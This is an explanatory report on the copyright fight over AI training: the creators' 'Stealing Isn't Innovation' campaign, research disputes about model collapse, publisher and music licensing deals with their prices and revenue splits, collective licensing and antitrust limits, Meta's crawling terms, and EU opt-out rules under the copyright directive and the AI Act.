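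The launch statement does not mention state AI laws or preemption, although Trump had signed the December order only six weeks earlier. The coalition had already addressed the subject in a May 2025 letter. It opposed the ten-year moratorium, saying it would endanger state laws on deepfakes and training disclosure, and argued that Congress normally sets baseline federal protections before displacing state rules. Thirty-three organisations signed that letter, including SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy, but not the RIAA or the National Music Publishers' Association.

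Leaving preemption out made sense for a campaign about licensing, because states cannot require copyright licences. Some coverage still linked the two disputes. PetaPixel ended its report on the launch by noting that federal officials and their industry allies wanted to influence how states regulate AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 shows that the two questions are separate, because it would bar states from regulating AI outside a national standard and also declare that unauthorised training is not fair use, according to the Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*.

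### The warning about model collapse

The coalition also argued that training AI on creators' work without paying them would damage AI itself. According to its launch statement, AI-generated "slop" is already raising the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when developers train new models on the output of older ones. The coalition added that creators who cannot earn a living will produce less, until developers have "nothing but synthetic material and slop" for training the next models.

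Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Nature, 2024). The main cause they identified is that every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose a regional idiom appears once in every two million sentences that people write. A sample of one million sentences will more likely than not miss it, leaving a model trained on that sample with no example to learn from. If the next model learns only from the first one's output, the idiom is unlikely to come back. Over many rounds, other rare material disappears too, and the output becomes more uniform. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors.

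To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation for every passage, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, later models became worse at predicting real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages. But when they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each round, they found "only minor degradation".

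Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that public discussion had greatly exaggerated the importance of such results. Many of the alarming experiments discard all existing data after each round of training, but in practice that data stays on the internet. In the mathematical work they reviewed, a model's error grows without limit if synthetic data replaces real data, but generally stays bounded if synthetic data is added to it, even when the human share of the total shrinks towards zero. In the simplest model of collapse from the Nature research, which they also examined, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of data points multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the original data. On that basis, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

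Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they read. One team saw an image generator's error double by the fifth round and then level off, and called that collapse. Another team took the same graph as evidence that collapse was avoidable, because the error had stopped growing.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With large datasets, models trained on a mixture containing one-third AI-rephrased web pages reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style material that AI had written from scratch did much worse, and mixtures containing that material produced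 some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. However, the successful synthetic text was rewritten human text, and the experiment covered only one round of training on models of up to three billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

Other researchers remain more worried. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a mathematical result in which a synthetic share of only 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, consider collapse inevitable when developers train on synthetic data alone, but they list fairly ordinary remedies, such as keeping enough real data, filtering out synthetic text, and using watermarks to identify it. The most widely supported concern is the loss of rare material. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss, and *Position* (2026), a separate paper on languages with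 little written text, argues that minority languages and marginalised groups would suffer most. In the middle of the year, *Dream machine* (2026) called the published evidence "mixed" on whether recent commercial models show any such decline.

The research therefore gives the campaign's warning only limited support. Developers already hold enormous archives of human writing, so a future model is unlikely to have "nothing but" synthetic material to learn from. Collapse also depends on what a dataset contains, not directly on whether the developer paid for it. A fully licensed model can produce just as much slop as an unlicensed one. The statement also offers no evidence for its economic argument that unpaid training reduces the amount of new human work. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that developers will still need new human work, because old archives contain no new slang, news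 or musical styles. Shumailov and colleagues themselves expected genuine human data to become more valuable as AI text spreads. That gives developers a commercial reason to buy licences, but it doesn't settle whether the law requires them to.

### The critics and the reply

Luke Hogg works at the Foundation for American Innovation and Nicholas Garcia at Public Knowledge, two policy organisations in Washington. In their essay of 20 February 2026, they asked what the campaign meant by theft. The word could mean collecting data from websites, which raises questions of consent and access; training, which raises the question of fair use; or producing output that copies a protected work. They pointed to the Anthropic case, in which a judge found that training on books was fair use but still held the company to account for getting millions of them from pirate sources. Calling all of this theft hides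 differences that courts were already ruling on.

Hogg and Garcia also distrusted the organisers. They recalled that in 2007 Universal Music used the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 to demand the removal of a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. They saw the same danger in the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas that the coalition supports, because it would create a broad new takedown system and a right in people's voices and faces that companies could license for up to ten years. If Congress required licences for training, they expected the winners to be large rights holders with big catalogues and large AI companies able to pay. They preferred acting against infringing output, requiring more transparency about training, and leaving several forms of compensation open.

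In its March reply, the Copyright Alliance called the two organisations "tech-aligned proxies" for the AI industry. It dismissed their examples of takedown abuse as old and selective, and objected that much of the essay was about the NO FAKES Act, while the campaign was about training. The Alliance thought the campaign's point about theft was clearly that developers who train on copyrighted works should get licences from willing sellers.

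The Alliance had a good answer on independent artists, arguing that if training needs no licence, they have "nothing to offer in a negotiation" and are worse off than under a system that favours big catalogues. But a legal right to be paid brings in little money if nobody negotiates with its owner. The Alliance wrote that practical ways to license independent work on a large scale already exist, but it did not name any or estimate what an individual would earn. It also did not address whether existing law treats training as infringement, a question the Anthropic ruling had made harder to answer with a slogan.

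The Alliance also accused the critics of trying to divide artists from the companies they work with, and described the two groups as more united than ever. The day after the launch, Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) had reported that labels, publishers and performers agree that AI companies should pay, but that their interests can diverge once the money arrives. Musicians' groups in several countries were already criticising the major labels for secrecy about their agreements with the music generators Suno and Udio.

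By autumn 2026, the American Federation of Musicians had sued Universal Music Group, Warner Records and Atlantic Records. The union announced the suit in *Human Made Human Paid*, accusing the labels of breaking their contract by licensing recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them. It was also negotiating a new agreement with the major labels, in which it wanted binding limits on the use of its members' work in AI. Talks were due to resume on 3 November. Both the union and the labels' trade body had been founding members of the Human Artistry Campaign.

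## Licensing: what has been sold, at what price, and who is paid

### What a training licence contains

When the campaign asked for licences in January 2026, AI developers had already been signing them for two and a half years. Most of the contracts are confidential, but the Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) gives the main terms of one, a 2024 agreement between the publisher HarperCollins and an unnamed AI company.

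The licence covers selected older nonfiction titles, and only if their authors agree. The AI company pays $5,000 per title for three years, after which it must renew or stop using the book to train, fine-tune or test models. The licence is non-exclusive, so other developers can buy the same rights. It limits what the model may reproduce in one user session to 200 consecutive words, 5 per cent of the book, or both. The company must act against users who try to infringe the books' copyright, and must not collect data from an agreed list of pirate sites.

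The Society supported the idea of a licence but doubted that two of these terms would work. A user could get around the output limit by extracting a book in small pieces over several sessions. The three-year term is also less restrictive than it appears, because a model keeps what it has learned from a book after the licence ends. If the developer does not have to remove that learning and later models build on earlier ones, the developer has little reason to renew and may pay only once.

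Publishers can sell rights other than training rights. A display licence lets a chatbot show extracts or summaries. A retrieval licence covers systems that look up documents while answering a question and pass them to the model, copying the documents anew each time. News publishers often sell these rights together with training rights, so the total price does not show what the training rights alone are worth.

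This matters in court because a market for training licences weakens a developer's fair use defence. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that OpenAI's deals with the publishers Axel Springer and News Corp mainly pay for access to paywalled articles and the right to summarise them. He also points out that Reddit does not own its users' posts and could not sue over their copyright. Google and OpenAI therefore seem to have paid Reddit mostly for reliable access.

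Stratton (2025), a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, takes the opposite view in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*. Stratton suggests that developers call their licences "access agreements" to protect the fair use defence, and cites expert evidence from a lawsuit against Anthropic that the reported deals do permit training. A contract can cover both access and training, and an outsider who hasn't seen it cannot tell how much of the fee is for each.

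### The deals

The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in July 2023. OpenAI later signed agreements with the Financial Times, Le Monde, Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Hearst, among others. Few prices are public. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2025) put News Corp's AI deal at a reported $250 million. The book and journal publishers Wiley, Oxford University Press and Informa (which owns Taylor & Francis) have also sold licences.

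Stratton counted about fifty publicly reported licensing deals for language models by early 2025, plus nearly 4,000 agreements made by Dow Jones. Dow Jones made those agreements with other news publishers, so they are weak evidence of how much AI developers are willing to buy.

The main music deals came two months before the campaign. On 19 November 2025, Warner Music Group settled its lawsuit against Udio, which generates songs from written prompts, and licensed its music for a subscription service due in 2026, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025). Warner's artists can choose whether to take part.

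Six days later, Warner and Suno, a competitor of Udio, announced a settlement. Suno agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and phase out its existing ones. Free users will not be able to download songs, and paying users will have a monthly download limit but can buy more. These limits make it harder to flood streaming services with AI-generated songs that compete with Warner's catalogue. Another start-up, Klay, which lets listeners remake songs in other styles, had by then obtained licences from all three major labels. The Copyright Alliance gave no price for any of these music deals.

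Training became a smaller part of AI licensing deals for text in 2026, according to Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Publishers were increasingly paid for material that chatbots summarise in their answers.

Intermediaries were also building catalogues for AI applications. One of them, Cashmere, already represented nearly 40 academic and professional publishers when it added material from Newstex, which supplies more than 1,600 publications (Copyhype, 2026). Publishers had about ten coordinated lawsuits under way against AI companies, and authors had at least 15, according to Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026).

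### What the HarperCollins price would mean for millions of books

HarperCollins and the author each receive half of the $5,000. The table applies the same price and split to larger collections. The price, the split and the number of books in The Pile (the training dataset described earlier) are published figures. The last two collection sizes are assumptions, as is the idea that every owner would accept the same price.

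| Collection | Titles | Cost for three years | Authors' half |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author's older books | 10 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Books in The Pile | 196,640 | $983 million | $492 million |
| Assumed collection | 1 million | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Larger assumed collection | 5 million | $25 billion | $12.5 billion |

Stratton cites OpenAI's $157 billion valuation in October 2024 to argue that developers can afford licences. The sum of $25 billion is about 16 per cent of that valuation. A valuation is not cash, but the largest technology companies could raise that much. A start-up would struggle to pay even for the books in The Pile.

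Books are also only a small part of what a large model learns from. If an average book has 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, five million books would provide 650 billion tokens, roughly 4 per cent of the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3. At the same price per token, all 15 trillion would cost about $577 billion. Nobody would pay book prices for forum posts, and the total shows why a price that works for books cannot simply be extended to the web.

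Licensing millions of books would probably cost well below $5,000 per book. A buyer would expect a bulk discount, and many obscure books would add little to a model. The cost of alternatives also limits the price. Court documents allege that Apple found it cheaper to buy and scan printed books than to license e-books, according to The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*. If courts allow that method, publishers will find it hard to charge much more than the cost of buying and scanning a copy.

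The Anthropic settlement will pay about $3,100 per title, Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. That money settles claims over past copying from pirate sites and does not buy permission for future use.

### How companies and creators divide the money

The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* argues that half is far too much for the publisher. The Guild says standard trade contracts let publishers sell a book and extracts from it, but leave other rights, including AI training, with the author. It therefore argues that a publisher that arranges a licence should keep only the equivalent of an agent's fee, plus the cost of work such as preparing files. At 15 per cent, a common rate for literary agents, the author would get $4,250, less those costs, instead of $2,500. HarperCollins defended its half by citing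 its work arranging the deal and preparing the books.

The Guild still praised HarperCollins for asking each author's permission and for paying the author's share directly instead of setting it against an advance. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, told Publishers Weekly (2024) that an author with ten titles would receive "meaningful money". For an author with one book, the payment comes to about $833 a year.

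Academic authors have often had less say. The Bookseller reported concerns that authors at Taylor & Francis, Wiley and Oxford University Press could not opt out of their publishers' deals, whereas Cambridge University Press asked 20,000 authors for permission. A publisher that owns the copyright may not legally need the author's consent. The campaign did not specify in its launch statement who should decide in such cases.

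Secrecy makes it hard for creators to judge an offer. HarperCollins asked authors to license their books to a company it did not name, so they could not consider the company's conduct or how much it could afford to pay. Musicians had similar complaints about the labels. Warner's agreement with Suno promises artists and songwriters control over the use of their names, voices and compositions in "new AI-generated music". That wording covers the model's output and does not clearly let a performer keep a recording out of training. It also does not mention session musicians, whose union later sued Warner Records.

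Complete Music Update observed that "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which was aimed at AI companies and lawmakers, did not include complaints about the labels' secrecy. Labels and musicians ran the campaign jointly, so it was very unlikely to include them. But a law requiring developers to buy licences would not by itself require labels to tell musicians what the licences earned.

Settlements raise the same problem. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to give up their claims to money from the Anthropic settlement for books long out of print, and to compensate authors whose works the publishers had failed to register.

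Many companies receive nothing. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, called News Corp's agreement with OpenAI an exception and said that anyone expecting such deals to save publishers was "absolutely kidding themselves".

### Collective licensing and antitrust law

Collective licensing, in which one body licenses many owners' works together and shares out the money, could include owners too small to negotiate alone. ASCAP, an American society of songwriters and music publishers, does this for public performances of music. A radio station can pay one fee for ASCAP's whole catalogue without contacting each songwriter.

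Something similar has begun for text. In July 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center added AI use to its annual licence for businesses. The licence covers using published material in a company's internal AI systems, which is much narrower than training a public chatbot.

Sharing out the money is harder for AI than for radio. ASCAP has data on which songs are played, and it saves money by not sending very small payments. There is no reliable way to tell which books or posts influenced a chatbot's answer. Sag concludes that a collective for language models could do no better than divide its income equally among everyone whose writing was in the training data, including anyone who had written a social media post. If developers paid $1 billion and 500 million people had a claim, each would get $2 before costs.

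Instead of dividing payments equally, a collective could pay for what went into the dataset, either at a fixed rate per book, as HarperCollins does, or at a rate based on length. It would need complete records from developers, which the Human Artistry Campaign's founding principles call for. This could work for books with known owners but would do little for anonymous posts.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, also limits how owners can negotiate together. It bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and novelists compete with one another as sellers. If a thousand novelists agreed never to license a book for less than $5,000, they would be fixing a price, which courts normally treat as illegal however reasonable the price is. An agreement to refuse all licences until a developer paid could count as a boycott. Labour law exempts unions from these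 rules when they bargain over their members' wages, but the exemption generally does not cover self-employed authors.

ASCAP shows how a collective can operate within these limits. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that such blanket licences are not automatically illegal, partly because no single songwriter can sell immediate access to a whole catalogue. ASCAP's members can still license their songs separately, and a court can set the fee if ASCAP and a user cannot agree. An AI collective with similar features would face less legal risk, but it would still face the cost and uncertainty of an antitrust case. The White House addressed this problem in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress.

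A voluntary collective also cannot license a book whose owner never joined. Some owners are dead, some companies have closed without a clear successor, and many people post online under false names. In a remark Stratton quotes, Anthropic told the U.S. Copyright Office that "most works are not actively managed and licensed in any way".

Developers could leave such works out or rely on fair use. Congress could also allow a collective to license works by owners who have not joined, hold their money and let them withdraw, as Nordic countries do in some fields. But owners who said nothing would then be treated as having given permission, which conflicts with the campaign's principle that owners must consent first.

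### Could licences supply a large model?

Stratton argues that licensing is feasible for professional work, leaving aside the rest of the web. One agreement with a large publisher can cover more than 100,000 titles, and the Association of American Publishers has only about 110 members. Agreements with fifteen news groups would cover 9.91 per cent of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a public training dataset, and 12.04 per cent of those in its successor. Stratton also quotes Meta's comment that a model works equally well with or without any particular item, so an owner who refuses a license cannot block the model's development.

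Meta's argument also works against authors, who have little power to demand a high price if a developer can easily do without any one book. Licensing from fifteen news groups is manageable, but it would still leave about nine-tenths of the addresses in OpenWebText unlicensed. OpenWebText also includes only pages that Reddit users had shared and approved, so the same publishers would probably account for a smaller share of a broad web crawl.

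Sag bases the opposite case on the amount of text involved. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, and the result would lack variety. Few owners control enough material to justify a negotiation, and one more book or post adds almost nothing to a model's value. Sag argues in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that licensing can sometimes handle millions of rights, as ASCAP does, but not billions.

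Supporters also point to companies that use only licensed material. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit, certifies models trained without unlicensed copyrighted work. According to Copyhype, a group of AI start-ups that build products on licensed content or help creators sell licences filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI in autumn 2026, arguing that development based on consent is commercially viable. These companies are good evidence that some products can be built this way. But none of these examples is a general chatbot comparable to the leading ones, and a product such as a music generator does not need a copy of most of the web.

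A licensing requirement could also strengthen the largest AI companies. The investment firm a16z said a company worth billions might afford licences while small start-ups would be "shut out of the development race entirely". Stratton fairly treats the remark as an admission that large developers can pay, but that does not answer the concern about competition. Non-exclusive contracts help because they stop a large company from buying the only licence, though prices based on a developer's revenue would help more.

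Several start-ups are trying to make licensing easier for small buyers and individual authors. One of them, Created by Humans, had signed up more than 100 authors by January 2025, including the biographer Walter Isaacson, who was also an investor, according to Fortune (2025). That is very few compared with the number of books in The Pile.

### Does "some firms pay" mean "all must pay"?

The campaign's launch statement presents existing deals as proof that AI companies know they need permission. That follows only if the deals are for training, other owners can make similar ones, and the law requires payment. The evidence for the first condition is mixed, because many deals also cover access, display or the settlement of a lawsuit. The second condition holds fairly well for large publishers and record labels, but poorly for forum posts and works whose owners nobody can find.

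The third step is a legal question that deals alone cannot settle. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, submitted in the OpenAI litigation on 29 October, Sag (2026) argues that licences bought for access or to avoid litigation do not establish a broader market, and that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. On that view, choosing to buy licences would not make a company legally obliged to pay.

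A developer that cannot license every web page may still be able to license novels or news archives. Stratton adds that developers have a reason to avoid or hide training licences while lawsuits continue, so the number of known deals may understate what is practical. Rights holders have a reason to seek and publicise deals, and the Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) lists agreements as evidence of a "robust and expanding" market.

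Copyright law gives a forum post the same basic protection as a novel, so a blanket rule requiring a licence for training would apply to both. A court could still distinguish between them under the fourth factor of fair use, which considers harm to the market for a work. It could find harm for novels that publishers already license and none for abandoned posts. That result would support the campaign's demand for licensing of professional work, but would let AI companies train on most of the web without paying.

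### Meta's commercial terms

In October 2026 Meta proposed terms that could have given it publishers' material without payment. The terms, which the news-industry site Nieman Lab reported on 15 October, would have let Meta crawl websites associated with a business account and use the content to develop its products. They were due to take effect on 30 October for businesses using Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other services.

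News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), sent on 22 October, called Meta's requirement that publishers agree to crawling an abuse of market power. A publisher could refuse only by giving up Meta's business tools and the audience they reach. The trade body also feared that the requirement would damage the licensing market, since a company that gets articles through its standard terms has no reason to buy them. It asked for a separate opt-in, so that publishers could use Meta's services without agreeing to crawling.

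Meta had already removed the word "train" from its terms on 16 October and limited the use of crawled content to "advertising and business products". The News/Media Alliance thought the remaining wording was too vague. Meta said the update did not change how it crawled websites and that owners could still use robots.txt (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*). The publishers replied that the terms did not commit Meta to obeying those files, and that blocking its advertising crawler could stop their advertisements from working.

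Meta postponed the terms to 20 November and then, on 5 November, paused them indefinitely. By then, courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions, the British competition authority had opened an investigation, and Senators Adam Schiff and Marsha Blackburn had asked Meta to withdraw the terms, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026).

The pause left Meta's existing terms in force. Its advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' websites, including for training (Southern, 2026, *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*). A publisher that advertises on Facebook may therefore have already given Meta permission to train on its website for free.

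## Opting out of AI training under European Union law

The publishers complained that Meta's terms did not commit the company to obeying robots.txt files, which can have legal force in the European Union. EU copyright law lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has objected in the right form. An adviser to the EU's highest court concluded in November 2026 that this rule covers AI training. If so, developers may generally train on the work of a European author who has not objected.

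### Two exceptions for mining

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) required member states to add two exceptions for text and data mining to their copyright laws. It defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to produce information, such as patterns or correlations. A medical researcher, for example, might search 50,000 articles for mentions of one protein. Anyone may use the facts in those articles, but the researcher's software usually has to copy the articles first, perhaps to convert them to a single format, and copying needs permission unless an exception applies.

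| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose, including profit |
| Condition on access | Lawful access to the work | Lawful access to the work |
| Can the owner refuse? | No, though owners may protect the security of their systems | Yes, by expressly reserving the right |
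| How long copies may be kept | As long as research needs them, including to check results, in secure storage | As long as mining needs them |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Not covered by the ban on such terms |

Article 4, which the Dutch delegation proposed as a late addition, is the one that matters to commercial developers. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* describes it as open to far more users than Article 3 but narrower in scope, because copyright owners can opt out.

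An author cannot opt out of Article 3. A university with lawful access to a novel can mine it for research even if the novelist objects, and it can work with a company in a public-private partnership. But an organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and could get preferential access to the results, so a developer cannot simply set up its own laboratory to use the exception. A company that copies a research dataset for a commercial product would need to rely on Article 4 or buy a licence.

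Article 4(3) lets owners object if they have "expressly reserved" their rights "in an appropriate manner". Under Recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the directive's articles, only machine-readable means are appropriate for material that is publicly available online. These include metadata (information stored with a file) and a website's terms and conditions. For other material, a contract or a public declaration may be enough.

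The right to object belongs to the rightholder, who is not always the person who made the work. The January 2026 campaign demanded an opt-out for "creators" without specifying whether it meant rightholders or the people who made the works.

Once the owner has objected, a developer needs a licence to mine the work commercially. European authors then have some protection that the American authors and musicians described earlier lack. When authors or performers transfer or license their rights, the directive calls for pay that is "appropriate and proportionate" to the value of those rights. A lump sum is allowed but should not be the rule. At least once a year, publishers and labels generally have to report what a work has earned, even if a confidentiality agreement is in place. These rules predate the market for training licences, and how well they work for a deal covering thousands of titles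 will depend on how publishers divide the income among the titles.

Under Recital 17, member states should not provide compensation for mining under the directive's exceptions, so a rights holder who has not objected gets nothing. The stated reason is that the research exception would cause minimal harm, yet the instruction covers "exceptions" in the plural. That reasoning fits a university studying protein names much better than a company selling a chatbot that writes novels.

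### An opt-out, step by step

Suppose a novelist has put ten short stories on a personal website and wants to keep out one developer's crawler, here called ExampleBot. The novelist adds a robots.txt file to the site with two lines:

`User-agent: ExampleBot`
`Disallow: /`

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for every page on the site. A crawler that complies requests this file before collecting any stories and, if the file names it, collects nothing.

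A crawler that ignores the file can still download the stories. But if the entry counts as a valid reservation in the EU, a developer that copies the stories anyway cannot rely on Article 4. Recital 18 also says that owners should be able to take measures to ensure that others respect their reservations, so the novelist could add a login or have the server refuse the crawler's requests.

Even if ExampleBot obeys, the entry leaves several gaps. Most obviously, it does not cover other crawlers. The novelist could replace the name with an asterisk to address all crawlers, but that would also turn away search engines. It is also unclear whether an objection to one developer's crawler counts as an objection to other developers. Article 4(3) requires an express reservation, and a developer whose crawler is not named in the file could reasonably say that it never received one. A general statement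 in the site's metadata or terms, reserving all text and data mining, would be safer.

Copies on other sites are a bigger problem, because the novelist cannot edit the robots.txt file of a magazine that has reprinted one of the stories. A developer may also never visit the novelist's site because it uses a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl. In that case, the novelist would have to block the crawler that built the collection. The novelist has a better argument if the copy came from a pirate site, even without an opt-out, because Article 4 covers only works that the developer accessed lawfully.

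ExampleBot also made copies before the novelist added the file. Article 4 lets a developer keep copies for as long as mining requires, but it does not specify what happens if the owner objects in the meantime. The novelist could argue that each new training run makes fresh copies, and that the objection applies to those. The developer would answer that it collected the stories lawfully and is still mining them. Both readings fit the text. The novelist's reading makes the opt-out more useful, but developers would have to check old datasets for new objections before each run.

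The file has even less effect on a model already trained on the stories. Article 4(3) covers permission to copy and does not require anyone to retrain or withdraw a model, so the novelist would have to show that the model itself contains a copy or that its output reproduces one of the stories.

### Objections attached to a place or to a work

A robots.txt file applies the objection to web addresses. This takes little effort, since one file can cover thousands of pages, and a crawler can read it before copying anything. But whoever runs the website controls the file. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site depends on the newspaper to object, and a newspaper that does object may block crawlers from an article whose author would have welcomed them.

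Metadata attaches the objection to the work. A photographer can store a reservation in the image file, and it will stay there when someone sends the file to another site, unless the site strips out metadata or someone takes a screenshot instead. Plain text is harder to label because anyone can paste a paragraph without the label. A developer could also remove a reservation while cleaning the dataset.

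With a registry, an owner would instead list a work once, and developers would compare their datasets with the list, wherever they had found their copies. This would cover copies reprinted in a magazine or collected in an old scrape. The matching would have to be reliable, since a translated or lightly edited story may not look like the registered version. Someone would also have to check that the person registering a song owned it. The registry would do little good unless developers were required to consult it.

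The wording of Article 4(3) gives some support to work-based objections, because owners reserve the use of "works", not of web addresses. On that reading, a novelist who has properly reserved a story once has reserved it everywhere. But a developer who finds an unmarked copy may have no way of knowing about the reservation. A common technical standard would help. The TDM Reservation Protocol is one standard built around Article 4(3). *EU act extracts*, from the web standards body W3C, reproduces the article as part of the protocol's legal background.

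Some critics think no technical standard can fix the underlying problem. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires countries to protect a work automatically from the moment it exists, without any "formality" such as registration. Bersh's *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne* argues that Article 4 reverses this by making protection against mining depend on the owner taking a step. A defender of the directive could reply that the owner still has full copyright without doing anything, and that the reservation only limits an exception to it. Under Recital 18, for example, reserving mining rights does not affect other uses. That reply is reasonable for exceptions with a small effect. It is less convincing if mining turns out to be among the most valuable uses of a work, because one of the most valuable parts of copyright would then depend on a formality.

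### What the AI Act adds

An owner who has objected can sue, but first has to find out that a developer copied the work. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places two copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The IPKat's *The EU AI Act has been published* quotes both from Article 53(1). Providers must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to "identify and comply with" reservations under Article 4(3), including through "state-of-the-art technologies". They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training.

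The duty to identify reservations moves some of the work from authors to developers. A company that never looked for robots.txt files could hardly claim to have a policy for identifying reservations, but it is less clear how much further it must look. "State-of-the-art technologies" could include checking the metadata of every image, or comparing a dataset with a registry if a good one existed, so the duty may grow as the tools improve.

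The summary is less helpful to an individual author. In Recital 107, the European Union (2024) asked for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", to protect trade secrets. It suggested listing the main datasets and describing other sources in a narrative. A novelist might therefore learn that a developer used a large archive of web pages, but not whether the archive contained a particular story. The American unions and record labels that wrote to the White House in 2025 asked for summaries detailed enough for owners to spot their works.

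Under the European Union's *Recital 108* (2024), the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but does not make a "work-by-work assessment" of that data. Copyright owners still have to bring their own claims in national courts.

To help providers comply, the AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A code of practice for general-purpose models came out the same month. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) recommends the code and the accompanying guidelines for understanding how to comply in practice.

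### Models trained outside Europe

Copyright is territorial. If a company copies a French novel onto a server in Virginia, American law normally governs the copying, and the company can argue fair use. A developer could therefore try to avoid EU copyright rules by training a model outside the EU and then selling it in Europe.

Recital 106 of the AI Act applies the duty to have a copyright policy to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training took place (European Union, 2024). The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe through lower copyright standards. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this rule with the American argument for fair use. A developer that won on fair use in New York would still have to meet the AI Act's duties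 in Europe.

The duty's application to training abroad is open to challenge because it appears only in the recital. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals help courts interpret a law but do not have the same legal force as its articles, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad. An American developer could argue that a policy "to comply with Union law" need not cover copies made in Virginia, where EU copyright law does not apply. The Commission could answer that the recital explains what the policy must include, and that a provider who dislikes the condition need not sell in Europe. The Commission's answer seems better, since the developer's reading would require almost nothing of companies that train in the United States. A court may still prefer the narrower wording of the article.

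If the recital holds, the developer would be breaking a market rule, which the Commission enforces. The recital does not make the copying in Virginia an infringement of French copyright, and the novelist would not automatically gain a right to damages.

### Enforcement from August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office's powers took effect. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that EU lawmakers kept that date although companies had asked for more time. The Omnibus amendments did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

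According to the journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures, have models taken off the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million, a much stronger reason to obey an opt-out than a lawsuit from one novelist.

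高 described a public tool through which any person or company can report suspected breaches within the AI Office's exclusive remit. Separate channels exist for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model and think its provider has not met its obligations, including on copyright policy. An author's server logs would be useful evidence for a complaint if they showed that a named crawler ignored a robots.txt file, but a crawler that used a false name would be much harder to catch.

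The AI Office can easily see that a provider has published no summary, but to show that a published policy does not work in practice, it would have to investigate how the company collects data. Recital 108 also discourages the Office from examining individual works. A whistleblower may be the most likely source of evidence that a policy is not working.

### Like Company v Google

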